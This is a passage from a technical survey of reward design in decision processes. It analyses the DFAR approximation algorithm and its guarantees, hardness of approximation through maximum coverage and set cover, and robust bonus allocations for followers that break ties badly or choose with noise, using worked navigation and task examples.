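As with knapsack, the problem is easy when the numbers are small. Ashvinkumar, Bernstein and Karczmarz (2024), in *Faster Approximation Algorithms for Restricted Shortest Paths in Directed Graphs*, trace an exact method for whole-number weights to 1966. The method's running time is proportional to the number of edges times the limit.

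### How DFAR works

DFAR first rounds all rewards to multiples of a step size $\varepsilon$. It then works backwards from the terminal states. For each state, it keeps a list of pairs, each giving the follower's and the leader's total rewards along some path from that state. A terminal state has the single pair $(0,0)$. For any other state, DFAR takes each action, adds the action's two rewards to every pair on the next state's list, and merges the results.

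It then deletes every dominated pair, meaning that another pair is at least as good for both parties and better for one. This is safe because any earlier stretch of road adds the same amounts to both pairs, so the dominated pair stays dominated. Inducing the better pair also requires no larger incentive, because the follower loses no more under it.

At the start state, DFAR discards the pairs that fail the test and picks the remaining pair with the highest leader payoff. It then retraces the path that produced this pair and posts the gap at each step.

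The navigation map from the first section shows the whole procedure. Ben-Porat and colleagues give these rewards for its six roads:

| Road | Worth to the driver | Worth to the app |
|---|---|---|
| Start to junction 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Start to junction 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Junction 1 to exit 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Junction 1 to exit 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Junction 2 to exit 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Junction 2 to exit 5 | 2 | 2 |

Junction 1 has the pairs $(2,1.5)$ and $(3,0)$, and junction 2 has $(3,0)$ and $(2,2)$. Neither list contains a dominated pair. Adding the first stretch of road gives four pairs at the start: $(7,3.5)$ and $(8,2)$ through junction 1, and $(7,3)$ and $(6,5)$ through junction 2. DFAR deletes $(7,3)$, because $(7,3.5)$ is just as good for the driver and better for the app.

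The driver's default is worth 8, so with a budget of 1 the path must be worth at least 7 to the driver. That excludes $(6,5)$, and DFAR picks $(7,3.5)$, the path through junction 1 to exit 3. The gap at the start is zero, since the default also goes through junction 1. At junction 1 the gap is $3-2=1$, so the app posts its whole budget on the road to exit 3. (The published example attaches this bonus to exit 3 itself, where the driver has no choices left.)

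A coarse grid can lead to a worse choice. With a step size of 1 and rewards rounded down, the app's reward of 1.5 becomes 1, and the paths worth $(7,3.5)$ and $(7,3)$ both appear as $(7,3)$. DFAR may then keep the second, which gives the app 0.5 less.

### What DFAR guarantees

If all rewards are already multiples of $\varepsilon$, DFAR finds the exact optimum. Ben-Porat and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so a path is worth between 0 and $H$ to the follower. The list for a state needs at most one pair for each multiple of $\varepsilon$ in that range, or about $H/\varepsilon$ pairs. The running time is

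$$O\left(\frac{|S||A|H}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{|A|H}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where the logarithm comes from sorting the pairs to find the dominated ones. Rewards with six decimal places require $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and up to a million pairs per step of the horizon, which is why an exact algorithm of this kind doesn't contradict NP-hardness.

For other rewards, the published guarantee is bicriteria. With a budget of $B+H\varepsilon$, the leader is supposed to earn at least the best payoff possible with a budget of $B$, less $H\varepsilon$. The argument is that, at each step of the path, rounding lowers the payoff by at most $\varepsilon$ and raises the budget needed by at most $\varepsilon$.

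This guarantee needs a correction (own derivation). Suppose a driver has three roads, worth 0.99, 0.5 and 0.3 to the driver and 0, 0.5 and 1 to the app. The budget is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, so the guarantee allows the app to spend 0.6. Rounding down turns the driver's 0.99 into 0.9, so the third road seems to need a bonus of 0.6. But with that bonus the driver would get only 0.9 from the third road, so the driver stays on the first and the app earns nothing. The app could have earned 0.5 by offering a bonus of 0.49 on the second road.

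Calculating the final bonuses from the true rewards would get the follower to take the chosen path, but here the bonuses total 0.69, over the limit. In general they can total almost $B+2H\varepsilon$, because rounding can affect both the default path and the chosen one. A better remedy is to round the gaps up, as STAR does, instead of rounding the follower's rewards. The bonus calculated for the third road is then 0.7, so DFAR picks the second. Rounded gaps never understate the bonus a path requires, and they overstate it by less than $H\varepsilon$, so the published guarantee holds again.

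Even after this repair, DFAR's guarantee is weaker than it has to be. Ashvinkumar and colleagues describe two older schemes for the shortest-path problem. One rounds only the quantity under the limit and finds a path at least as short as the best one, but may exceed the limit slightly. The other rounds only the objective, so it respects the limit but may return a slightly longer path. *Approximation Algorithms for Directed Weighted Spanners* (2023) uses a scheme of the second kind as a building block, with a cost at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the minimum. Ashvinkumar and colleagues' own algorithms allow errors in both quantities in exchange for greater speed. DFAR has both errors without a comparable gain in speed.

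Both older ideas carry over to reward design (own derivation). The STAR table above rounds only the gaps, so a leader that can spend $B+H\varepsilon$ earns at least the optimum for $B$. A leader with a firm budget should round only its own rewards and record the exact minimum loss to the follower for each state and rounded payoff. It then stays within $B$ and falls short of the best payoff by less than $H\varepsilon$.

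That leader can also get within any chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the optimum, provided its rewards are non-negative. It first removes every road that isn't on an affordable path. If $r$ is its largest reward on a remaining road, the optimum is at least $r$, so a step size of $\alpha r/H$ limits the loss to a fraction $\alpha$ of the optimum. The table then has about $H^2/\alpha$ payoff levels per state. This is an FPTAS in the strict sense, and the leader stays within its budget.

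### Processes with cycles

A decision process can contain cycles, as when a driver circles the block and passes the same junction several times. Ben-Porat and colleagues remove these cycles by making $H$ copies of every state, one for each time step. Every action then leads from a copy for one time step to a copy for the next. DFAR runs on the resulting $|S|H$ states, which multiplies the factor $|S|$ in its running time by $H$.

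However, the copies change the problem because each one has its own bonus. Consider a single state in which the follower chooses at every step between resting, worth 1 to the follower, and working, worth 1 to the leader. In the original process, a single bonus of 1 for working applies at every step, so over ten steps the leader earns 10 from a budget of 1. After unrolling, each step needs a separate bonus, so the same budget buys only one step of work (own derivation). The unrolled version suits coupons that are valid at one time. For a standing offer that the follower can collect repeatedly, DFAR's result may be far from the best.

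### The simulations

Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR on invented maps, since realistic rewards for both parties are hard to obtain. Each map has a start state and five layers of ten states. Every state has ten actions, each leading to a different state in the next layer, and all rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Such a map has 100,000 paths, few enough for a brute-force search to find the optimum. The results are averages over 10,000 maps, and the experiments took about 15 hours on an ordinary desktop computer.

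In the first experiment, the budget was 1 and the step size varied. DFAR's average payoff always lay between the theoretical lower bound and the optimum. The payoff did not fall smoothly as the grid became coarser, because the highest reward on the grid rises and falls as the step size grows. That reward is 0.99 with a step size of 0.33, but only 0.68 with a step size of 0.34.

The second experiment varied the budget from 0 to 2 for step sizes of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. With no budget, the leader earned 2.5 on average at every step size, the expected sum of five random rewards with a mean of 0.5. Finer grids gave higher payoffs, and DFAR came closer to the optimum as the budget grew. On the coarsest grid, $H\varepsilon=1$, so the theoretical lower bound for a budget of 1 is the best payoff with no budget, minus 1. This bound averages 1.5, which is less than the 2.5 the leader would have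 earned by offering nothing.

Results on these maps are weak evidence about the instances that make the problem hard. Röglin (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization*, proves that a knapsack problem with $n$ items and uniformly random weights has at most $n^2+1$ undominated selections on average, and extends the polynomial bound to shortest paths with two criteria. An algorithm that kept exact pairs without rounding would therefore probably work on random maps too. In the worst case, all $2^n$ selections are undominated. Röglin's example gives item $i$ a value and a weight of $2^i$, which on the 2008 chain means that the leader gains exactly what the follower loses. Independent random rewards almost never produce such a direct conflict of interest. However, Röglin also shows that a little random noise in the weights makes the expected number of undominated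 selections polynomial, so real maps may be closer to the random ones than to the worst case.

Averages also obscure failures at thresholds. A leader that offers just under the required bonus on one map loses the entire gain there, but this barely changes a mean over 10,000 maps. The simulated follower always responds exactly as the model predicts, so the experiments can't measure how often a real driver, who values a coupon slightly differently, would stay on the default route.

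## Why these approximation guarantees do not extend to all decision processes

STAR's guarantee holds only when the decision process is a tree, and DFAR's only when every action has a known outcome. Some processes meet neither condition. For example, a driver's starting point may be random, and several roads may lead to the same place. One bonus can then change the follower's choice in many states. Choosing which bonuses to offer becomes a covering problem, and unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a solution closer than a fixed distance to the best one.

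### One coupon for two junctions

Suppose traffic sends a driver to junction X or junction Y with equal probability. From either junction, the driver can go straight home, which is worth 1 to the driver and 0 to the app, or go to a shop, which is worth 0 to the driver and 1 to the app. Both junctions have a road to the same shop.

The gap is 1 at each junction, so the gap formula gives a cost of 2 for inducing both detours. But a single coupon of 1 at the shop makes the detour worth 1 from either junction, so the true cost is 1 (own derivation). With $n$ junctions around the shop, the gaps add up to $n$, but the coupon still costs 1. A leader with a budget of 1 that relied on the gap formula would induce the detour at only one junction and earn $1/n$ instead of 1.

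Ben-Porat and colleagues state in their appendix, without restricting the claim to trees, that posting the gap in every state uses the least budget to induce a policy, but the shop is a counterexample. Their two algorithms are unaffected because on a tree or a deterministic map, no single policy can bring the follower to a state by two different routes.

The accounting from the section on trees shows where the formula breaks. As before, let $W_s$ be the amount by which the bonuses raise the follower's value in state $s$. If states can have several parents but the process has no cycles, the bonuses add up to

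$$\sum b=\sum g+W_{s_0}+\sum_{s'\ne s_0}(1-q_{s'})\,W_{s'},$$

where $q_{s'}$ adds up the probabilities of moving to $s'$ from each parent that the target policy can reach (own derivation). On a tree $q_{s'}$ is at most 1, so raising the follower's value never saves money. The shop has two parents that each lead to it with certainty, so $q=2$, and raising its value by 1 cuts the total from 2 to 1. The gap formula stays correct on any acyclic process where no $q_{s'}$ exceeds 1.

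The shared states make it hard for the leader to choose a target policy, but once it has one, it can still use a linear program to find the smallest total bonus that induces it.

### The coverage reduction

In the maximum coverage problem, the task is to pick $k$ sets from a list so that together they contain as many elements as possible. This becomes a reward design problem if each element is a junction, each set is a shop, and a road runs from each junction to every shop whose set contains the junction's element. The trip starts at one of the $n$ junctions, chosen uniformly at random, and ends after the shop. The rewards are the same as before, and the budget is $k$.

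Here is an instance with six junctions, three shops and a budget of 2:

| Shop | Junctions with a road to it |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Coupons at A and B convert all six junctions, so the app earns 1. If the app started with C, the best single shop, it could convert only five junctions and would earn $5/6$.

The leader can also post coupons on individual roads, so one has to check that mixing the two kinds doesn't stretch the budget. A driver goes to a shop only if the coupon on the road and the coupon at the shop add up to at least 1. Suppose the shop's coupon is $x\le 1$ and drivers go there from $c\ge 1$ junctions. The coupons for this shop then cost at least

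$$x+c(1-x)=1+(c-1)(1-x)\ \ge\ 1.$$

A shop coupon above 1 costs more than 1 by itself. Every shop in use therefore costs at least 1, and a budget of $k$ pays for at most $k$ shops. Conversely, $k$ coupons of 1 convert every junction that the chosen shops can serve. The leader's best payoff is therefore the largest number of elements that $k$ sets can cover, divided by $n$ (own derivation). The reduction also works if the leader may attach bonuses only to states, since it needs only the shop coupons.

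In 1998, Feige settled how well an efficient algorithm can do on maximum coverage. *Tight Running Time Lower Bounds for Strong Inapproximability of Maximum k-Coverage* (2019) restates the theorem as a reduction from label cover, a problem about assigning labels to satisfy a list of constraints. If some labelling satisfies every constraint, $k$ sets cover every element, but if every labelling falls far short, no $k$ sets cover more than a fraction $1-1/e+\varepsilon$ of the elements, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. Telling the two cases apart is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for reward design can guarantee more than $1-1/e$, about 63 per cent, of the best payoff at the original budget.

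*Approximation thresholds for combinatorial optimization problems* explains that an algorithm for maximum coverage reaches this limit by repeatedly picking the set that covers the most uncovered elements. It adds that the limit applies even when all sets have the same size, all elements belong to equally many sets, and $k$ is just large enough for a perfect cover without overlaps. On those instances, picking $k$ sets at random also covers about 63 per cent of the elements. For reward design in general, 63 per cent is only an upper bound, and the reduction doesn't provide an algorithm that reaches it on other processes.

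### Overspending a little does not help

STAR avoids a loss in payoff by using a budget of $(1+\alpha)B$. Suppose an efficient algorithm offered the same guarantee on every process. We could run it on the coverage instance with $k=1,2,3,\dots$ until it converted every junction. This would happen by the time $k$ reached the size of the smallest full cover, and the algorithm would use at most $(1+\alpha)k$ shops. The procedure would therefore approximate set cover, the problem of covering everything with as few sets as possible, within a factor of $1+\alpha$.

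Dinur and Steurer proved in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013) that approximating set cover within $(1-\varepsilon)\ln n$ is NP-hard for every $\varepsilon>0$. This factor grows without limit as $n$ increases, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant factor $\alpha$ unless P = NP. With a thousand junctions, $\ln n$ is about 6.9.

An algorithm that may both exceed the budget and fall short of the best payoff also faces a limit (own derivation). Suppose that, whenever $k$ shops could serve all the junctions, it could spend $\beta k$ and leave unconverted a fraction smaller than $e^{-\beta}$ by some fixed margin. The same $k$ shops could still serve the remaining junctions, so the algorithm could be run on them again, and repeating this would convert every junction in fewer than about $(\ln n)/\beta$ rounds. Each round would cost $\beta k$, so the total would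 be below $k\ln n$ by a constant factor, contradicting the set cover theorem. A leader that spends $\beta B$ therefore cannot be guaranteed more than $1-e^{-\beta}$ of the best payoff for $B$. Overspending by 1 per cent raises this limit from 63.2 to 63.6 per cent, and doubling the budget raises it to 86 per cent.

### Expected payments are different

This argument depends on the cap applying to posted bonuses. If the cap applies to expected payments instead, a coupon at a shared shop costs more when more drivers collect it, so each converted junction uses $1/n$ of the budget whichever shop serves it. The leader then gains nothing from choosing among shops carefully, and the coverage instance becomes easy.

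More generally, if the leader can put bonuses on state-action pairs, the smallest expected payment that induces a policy equals the follower's loss from following that policy, on any decision process (own derivation). If the leader paid less, the follower would go back to its default policy. The leader can achieve this minimum by setting the bonus for each action in the policy equal to its gap, which is what the follower would lose by taking that action once and then acting optimally. These bonuses total exactly the follower's loss in expectation, because they leave its value in every state unchanged.

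The leader must then find its preferred policy among those that cost the follower at most $B$ on average. McMahan's algorithm for constrained decision-making, described in the section on trees, approximates solutions to problems of this form. The policy it returns may take different actions in the same state depending on the path taken there, so the leader could use it only if an indifferent follower also broke ties based on that path. The argument also doesn't cover Zhang and Parkes's rule, which attaches bonuses to states and caps each bonus.

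### Steering a follower away from forbidden actions

The published work closest to the coverage reduction is by Banihashem and colleagues. Their designer steers a follower away from forbidden actions. It has no budget but tries to keep the reward changes small, measured by the square root of the sum of their squares. The approximation factor they ruled out, given in an earlier section, can be close to 100 for a process with 10,000 state-action pairs.

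The proof starts from exact cover, the problem of covering $3k$ elements with $k$ triples. The decision process first moves at random to a state representing one of the elements. There, the agent can take a forbidden action or a permitted action that leads to the state of a triple containing that element. The permitted actions fall just short of the required advantage over the forbidden one, and raising the reward by 1 in one of those triple states makes up the difference. If an exact cover exists, the designer can raise the reward by 1 in the states of its $k$ triples, a change of size $\sqrt{k}$.

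The construction so far resembles the shops, but two additions make the result much stronger. The first is an extra state with a forbidden action that leads to a randomly chosen triple state. If the designer raises the rewards at the triple states by noticeably more than $k$ in total, the forbidden action becomes too attractive, so the extra state limits the total increase. The second addition is many copies of the element states and the extra state, with only one copy of each triple state. A designer without an exact cover then has to correct the rewards at every copy of some state, which makes the required change very large.

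The same devices strengthen the coverage reduction (own derivation). Suppose there are $l$ shops, and add a second kind of junction, where the driver's default suits the app. The default is worth $k/l$ to the driver and 1 to the app. The driver can instead take a road that leads to a random shop, which earns the app nothing. To the driver, this road is worth the total value of the shop coupons divided by $l$, so it beats the default when that total exceeds $k$. Then replace every junction of either kind with $N$ copies, and let a trip start at the second kind with probability $1/(e+1)$, about 27 per cent.

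If $k$ shops can serve every junction of the first kind, the app can earn 1 with a budget of $k$. In Feige's other case, it has two poor choices:

- It can keep the shop coupons below $k+\tfrac12$ in total. At most $k$ shops then have a coupon above $1-\tfrac{1}{2(k+1)}$, and they serve about 63 per cent of the first kind. Any other junction of that kind needs a coupon of its own of at least $\tfrac{1}{2(k+1)}$.
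- It can post more at the shops and convert all of the first kind. Every junction of the second kind then needs its own coupon of at least $\tfrac{1}{2l}$ to keep the driver from gambling.

If $N is large enough, even a much larger budget pays for individual coupons at only a negligible share of the copies. Either choice leaves the app with about $e/(e+1)$, or 73 per cent. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 73 per cent of the best payoff for $B$, even if it can spend $|S|^{1-p}$ times $B$, for any constant $p$ between 0 and 1. In the plain coverage instance, a leader could eventually reach the full payoff by spending more, but here the extra coupons at the shops worsen behaviour elsewhere.

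Banihashem and colleagues also find that their problem is easy on processes where all actions in a state have the same effect on what happens next. The follower then has no reason to look ahead, and the designer can set the rewards one state at a time. States in such a process may have many parents, but the follower's choice of action does not change its chance of reaching a shared state.

### Placing rewards for agents that wander

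A shared location can cause the same difficulty even when nobody responds to incentives. *Robust Reward Placement under Uncertainty* (Petsinis, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers an advertiser that buys billboard sites within a budget. People move through the network at random, following one of several known patterns, but the advertiser doesn't know which. It wants a placement that does well under every pattern, compared with the best placement for that pattern.

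In the example, the advertiser can afford one site. Everyone passes site B in sunny weather, but it yields only 0.6 in rain. Site D does well in rain but poorly in sunny weather. Site C yields 0.9 in either weather, so a cautious advertiser picks C.

With a single movement pattern, this is a knapsack problem, since the rewards from different sites add up. For several patterns, Petsinis and colleagues give a reduction from hitting set, where one must pick items so that every subset in a collection contains at least one of them. Each item becomes a site that costs 1, and each subset becomes a movement pattern that takes people only to the sites in that subset. A placement that misses a subset earns nothing under that subset's pattern, so the worst-case score is above zero exactly when the placement hits every subset.

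Any algorithm with a positive approximation factor would therefore have to find a hitting set whenever the budget allowed one. Hitting set is set cover with the roles of items and subsets exchanged, so Dinur and Steurer's theorem applies again. Petsinis and colleagues conclude that an efficient algorithm needs about $\ln|\Pi|$ times the budget to guarantee even a factor of $1/n^{1-\varepsilon}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of patterns and $n$ is the total number of sites and other states.

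At the original budget, this is much worse than the 63 per cent ceiling from the coverage reduction, because the advertiser's score depends on its worst pattern. The app's payoff is an average over junctions, so failing to serve one junction lowers the payoff by only $1/n$.

Their algorithm, Ψ-Saturate, comes within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case score by exceeding the budget by a factor of order $(\ln|\Pi|)/\epsilon$. For 100 patterns and $\epsilon=0.1$, that expression is about 46, before any constant. The running time is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that it can grow with the magnitude of the numbers in the input. STAR's overspend, by contrast, can be as small as the leader likes, though a smaller overspend takes longer to compute.

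### Other general results, and newer algorithms

Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) had already suggested, in *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making*, that policy teaching is hard to approximate in general. In their model, a leader influences a follower by revealing information instead of making payments. They found an efficient algorithm for a follower that cares only about the next reward. For a follower that looks ahead, they proved that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum unless P = NP. They say that their hardness results extend to changing a follower's rewards.

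A small example shows how a follower that looks ahead can reduce the leader's payoff. A leader that reveals everything it knows earns 6 from a short-sighted follower, which soon moves on to the state the leader wants. It earns only 4/3 from a far-sighted follower, which keeps returning for more information. The leader can counter this by threatening to stop providing information if the follower ignores its advice, and an efficient algorithm can compute the best strategy of this kind. A leader that posts fixed bonuses in advance can't make such a threat, because it can't withdraw a bonus after the follower disobeys.

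Ben-Porat and colleagues left more general classes of decision process to future work, and as of late 2026 nobody appears to have published an approximation algorithm with a proven guarantee for any of them. The nearest new results concern contracts. *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (Feldman, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2026) studies an employer that pays many workers for separate tasks from one budget. The employer sees only the quality of each result, not the effort behind it, and total payments must stay within the budget whatever the results. It approaches the workers one at a time, so it can reuse money set aside for a bonus that a worker didn't earn.

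If the employer could see effort, this would again be knapsack. With hidden effort, the best guarantee depends on which quantities can grow:

| What is limited | Guaranteed share of the best payoff |
|---|---|
| Number of effort levels | $\frac{1}{16(1+\epsilon)}$ |
| Number of possible outcomes per task | $\frac{1}{16}$ |
| Number of workers, $n$ | $\frac{1}{n}$ |
| None of these | No constant share unless P = NP |

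The guarantee in the third row is the best possible for each fixed $n\ge 2$ unless P = NP. The first two rows list only what the algorithms are known to achieve, and a sixteenth of the optimum is far from STAR's guarantee.

These algorithms don't solve the shared-shop problem. In Feldman and colleagues' main model, each worker has a separate task and contract, so each payment affects only one worker's choices. The employer can also wait for one result before making the next offer, whereas the app has to post all its coupons before the driver's starting point is known.

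## 2024 to 2025: reward design that tolerates errors about the follower

The approximation algorithms above assume a follower that responds exactly as the leader's model predicts and breaks ties in the leader's favour. Wu and colleagues look for bonuses that still work when the follower breaks ties against the leader, misjudges what the bonuses are worth, or chooses imperfectly. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025. The theorems and figures below are from the preprint.

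### Plans with no budget to spare

Ben-Porat and colleagues observed that the smallest sufficient bonuses leave the follower no better off than its default, so harmful ties arise when the leader spends as little as possible. On the first grid in the opening section, the leader's whole budget is only enough to tie the two goals, so the optimistic value is 1 and the pessimistic value is 0.

The three-task example has the same weakness. With a budget of 50, the leader can offer bonuses of 20 for task two and 30 for task three, which equal the follower's costs. The leader earns 220 if the follower breaks both ties in its favour and nothing if the follower skips both tasks. To guarantee a task, the leader must pay more than the follower's cost, so it can guarantee only sets of tasks that cost less than 50 in total. The best such set is tasks one and three, which cost 40. Bonuses of 15 and 35 make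 the follower strictly prefer to do both, so the best pessimistic value is 180, compared with an optimistic value of 220 (own derivation).

Requiring a unique best response would be too strict, because some ties are harmless. On the second grid in the opening section, for example, no bonus can break the ties between certain routes, but the leader earns the same from each.

### Regions and margins

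The definition that Wu and colleagues use starts from a fixed policy $\pi$ and considers which bonuses make it a best response. Their leader posts bonuses on a selected set of states $S_d$. Let $n_s(\pi)$ be the average number of times that a follower playing $\pi$ visits state $s$, with later visits discounted. The follower's total is then

$$V(\pi,R_F+b)=V(\pi,R_F)+\sum_{s\in S_d}b(s)\,n_s(\pi).$$

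The policy is a best response if this total is at least as large as the total for every other policy. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the bonuses, so the bonuses that satisfy all of them form a convex region with flat sides. In the two-road example, the region for turning left is $b\ge 1$ and the region for turning right is $b\le 1$, so they meet at $b=1$, where the two policies tie.

A set of bonuses is an interior point of a region if every small change to the bonuses stays inside the region. Its margin is the largest $c$ such that $b+d$ remains in the region for every change $d$ with

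$$\sum_{s\in S_d}|d(s)|\le c.$$

Wu and colleagues call the bonuses an optimal interior-point allocation if the policy also gives the leader the best optimistic payoff that its budget allows, written $v^*$ here.

In the three-task example, the follower does tasks one and three and skips task two when the bonus is at least 10 for task one, at most 20 for task two and at least 30 for task three. Bonuses of 15, 0 and 35 are 5, 20 and 5 away from these limits, so the margin is 5. Bonuses of 0, 20 and 30, which could earn the leader 220, are on the edge of their region, so their margin is zero. On the first grid, the region for the lesser goal starts at a bonus of 1, so a leader with a budget of 1 can reach only its edge.

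The leader can ignore randomized policies. A follower randomizes only between actions that are equally good for it, so always taking one of them is also a best response. The leader's payoff from a randomized policy is an average of its payoffs from deterministic ones. None of these can give the leader more than $v^*$, so if the average equals $v^*$, each of them gives exactly $v^*$. Any bonuses that sustain an optimal randomized policy therefore also sustain an optimal deterministic one, with at least as large a margin.

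### How a margin protects the leader

One inequality explains most of the protection. Let $b$ have margin $c$ in the region of $\pi$, and let $\pi'$ be any other policy. If the leader raises the bonus in state $s$ by $c$, the policy $\pi$ is still a best response. The increase adds $c\,n_s(\pi)$ to the follower's total from $\pi$ and $c\,n_s(\pi')$ to its total from $\pi'$, so $\pi$ must have been ahead by at least $c\,(n_s(\pi')-n_s(\pi))$ beforehand. Lowering the bonus by $c$ gives the same inequality with the sign reversed. Together they show that

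$$V(\pi,R_F+b)-V(\pi',R_F+b)\ \ge\ c\,\big|n_s(\pi')-n_s(\pi)\big|$$

for every state $s$ in $S_d$. A follower that visits a bonus state more or less often than the leader intended therefore gives up some of its own reward.

If $\pi'$ ties with $\pi$, the left side is zero, so both policies visit every bonus state equally often. The main results assume that the leader earns rewards only in those states, so both policies give it the same value. The optimistic and pessimistic values are therefore equal, and the leader earns $v^*$ however the follower breaks ties. The harmless ties on the second grid are of this kind.

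Suppose the follower misperceives the bonuses $b$ as $b+d$, where the errors in $d$ add up to less than $c$. The perceived bonuses still lie in the interior of the same region, so the leader still earns $v^*$, even if the follower also breaks ties against the leader.

The guarantee is cautious because it adds up errors at different states. If the follower undervalues the bonuses of 15 and 35 by 4 each, the total error is 8, which exceeds the margin of 5. The follower still does both tasks, since it sees bonuses of 11 and 31. The margin is also defined so that any change in behaviour is a failure, even one the leader would welcome. For example, a leader that posts 50 for task three alone has a margin of only 10, because an error of more than 10 could make the follower do task one as well (own derivation).

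This margin covers errors about the bonuses but not about the follower's other rewards, such as the value of a real target to an attacker. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2025) learn those rewards instead of tolerating errors about them. They also analyse when the same incentives are optimal for two reward functions that are "policy invariant". Such a condition matters because two followers who behave identically without bonuses can need bonuses of very different sizes to change their behaviour.

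### A follower that chooses with some noise

The third kind of error comes from the follower's own choices. Wu and colleagues model a follower that gets a bonus at each step, in addition to its reward, equal to $\tau$ times the entropy of its choice. Entropy measures how evenly the follower spreads its probability over the actions. The follower therefore chooses by a soft-max rule like Yu and Ho's, with $1/\tau$ in place of their $\beta$. When $\tau$ is small, it comes close to maximizing its reward.

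With $|A|$ actions, the entropy of one choice is at most $\ln|A|$. Over the whole discounted process, the follower therefore gives up at most

$$L=\frac{\tau\ln|A|}{1-\gamma}$$

of its ordinary reward for the sake of randomness. Let $\rho$ be the difference between the follower's best total and its total from the best deterministic policy that is not a best response. Any randomized policy earns the same as some lottery over deterministic policies. If this lottery selects policies that are not best responses with probability $q$, the follower loses at least $q\rho$ on average, so $q$ is at most $L/\rho$. The rest of the time it plays a best response, which is worth $v^*$ to the leader. If the leader's rewards are never negative, it earns at least $(1-L/\rho)\,v^*$ (own derivation).

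The published bound allows twice the loss:

$$\text{leader's payoff}\ \ge\ \left(1-\frac{2\tau\ln|A|}{\rho(1-\gamma)}\right)v^*.$$

With four actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\rho=0.1$, the bound guarantees 97 per cent of $v^*$ at $\tau=0.0001$ and 72 per cent at $\tau=0.001$. At $\tau=0.01$ the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is useful only if the noise is small compared with what the follower would lose by switching to its next-best policy.

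Wu and colleagues extend this kind of result to a near-optimal follower, which may choose any policy within $\delta$ of its best. Gan and colleagues studied such followers in one-shot games. The inequality above also gives a bound in terms of the margin (own derivation). A follower that loses at most $\delta$ can change its average number of visits to each bonus state by at most $\delta/c$. If each visit is worth 1 to the leader, the leader loses at most $|S_d|\,\delta/c$, so doubling the margin halves this bound.

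### When the budget allows a margin

On the first grid and in the three-task example, the leader has to spend its whole budget to reach the best payoff, and no optimal allocation has a positive margin. Wu and colleagues prove that, for leaders that earn only in the bonus states, an optimal interior-point allocation exists exactly when some optimal allocation leaves part of the budget unspent. They also prove that one exists exactly when some allocation gives the leader $v^*$ however the follower breaks ties.

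The reasons for both can be set out in three steps (own derivation):

1. If an optimal allocation leaves some budget, the leader can add a tiny extra bonus in each bonus state, in proportion to what it earns there. The follower then breaks its former ties as the leader wants. If the extra amounts are small enough, no policy that was behind can catch up.
2. Now take any bonuses that guarantee $v^*$ and change them slightly. The only possible best responses are policies that were already tied for best, and all of these give the leader $v^*$. There are finitely many deterministic ones, and their regions fill the whole neighbourhood. Finitely many flat sheets can't fill a solid space, so at least one of the regions has an interior.
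3. If the leader has an interior point, it can lower one of the bonuses slightly without changing the follower's best response. This gives an optimal allocation with some budget unspent.

The first step is a version of a remedy that game theorists have long used informally, perturbing the leader's strategy to break ties. Wu and colleagues describe their method as its formal algorithmic counterpart. The second step means that a leader that can protect itself against ties can always get some protection against misperception too.

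These steps also show that the best pessimistic value for a budget $B$ equals the best optimistic value for a budget just below $B$ (own derivation). In the three-task example, a leader with a budget of 49.99 can earn at most 180.

According to the abstract of the journal version, the robust solution exists "under mild conditions". The condition on the budget is mild because the best payoff rises in a finite number of jumps as the budget grows, and the condition fails only at those jumps. But meeting the condition doesn't ensure a useful margin. For example, a budget of 50.01 would be enough for tasks two and three with a margin of only 0.005.

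### Leaders that earn elsewhere

The main results need the assumption about the leader's rewards because bonuses in $S_d$ can only distinguish policies by how often they visit $S_d$. Suppose the app can post a coupon only at a shop, and two equally fast roads lead there, one of which passes a billboard that earns the app money. The driver is indifferent between the roads, whatever the coupon is worth. A generous coupon is an interior point of the region for driving past the billboard to the shop, but the driver may still take the other road (own derivation).

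Wu and colleagues handle general leader rewards by applying the definition to the follower's entire reward function. A reward function is an interior point if the policy stays optimal after any small change to the reward for any action in any state. The inequality above then applies to how often the follower takes each action in each state, so policies can tie only if these frequencies are all the same. This makes the follower's best response effectively unique, so the leader's payoff no longer depends on how ties are broken, whatever the leader's rewards are. The new margin also covers errors about all of the follower's rewards, provided that the errors add up to less than the margin.

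This stronger condition is often impossible to meet. On the second grid, some routes tie under every bonus, so the leader can't create an interior-point reward function, even though those ties don't hurt the leader. Duplicate actions in a state the follower visits cause the same failure, as they did for the constraint Zhang and Parkes used in 2008. Wu and colleagues leave open what condition is necessary and sufficient for an interior-point reward function to exist. The problem doesn't arise if the leader can post bonuses wherever it earns something, because the original definition then works (own derivation).

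### Finding the largest margin

The method for finding an optimal interior-point allocation has two stages. The first solves a mixed-integer program for the ordinary problem, in which the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, to find $v^*$. The second searches among the bonuses that give the leader $v^*$ for those with the largest margin.

The second stage must ensure that the policy remains a best response under infinitely many possible changes to the bonuses. Because the region is convex, it is enough to check the extreme cases, in which the whole error falls on a single bonus. Each bonus state has two such cases, one that raises its bonus by $c$ and one that lowers it by $c$. With two bonus states, the same policy must therefore be a best response in four versions of the follower's decision problem.

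Wu and colleagues found the largest achievable margin by bisection. They started with a range from zero to the whole budget and used a solver to check whether the midpoint was achievable. Each check halved the range but required solving a mixed-integer program. The exact robust problem is unlikely to have an efficient algorithm in general.

The order of the two stages matters when the budget is only slightly larger than the best plan requires. With a budget of 52, the three-task example offers these choices (own derivation):

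| Tasks | Worth to the leader | Bonuses | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two and three | 220 | 21 and 31 | 1 |
| One and three | 180 | 16 and 36 | 6 |
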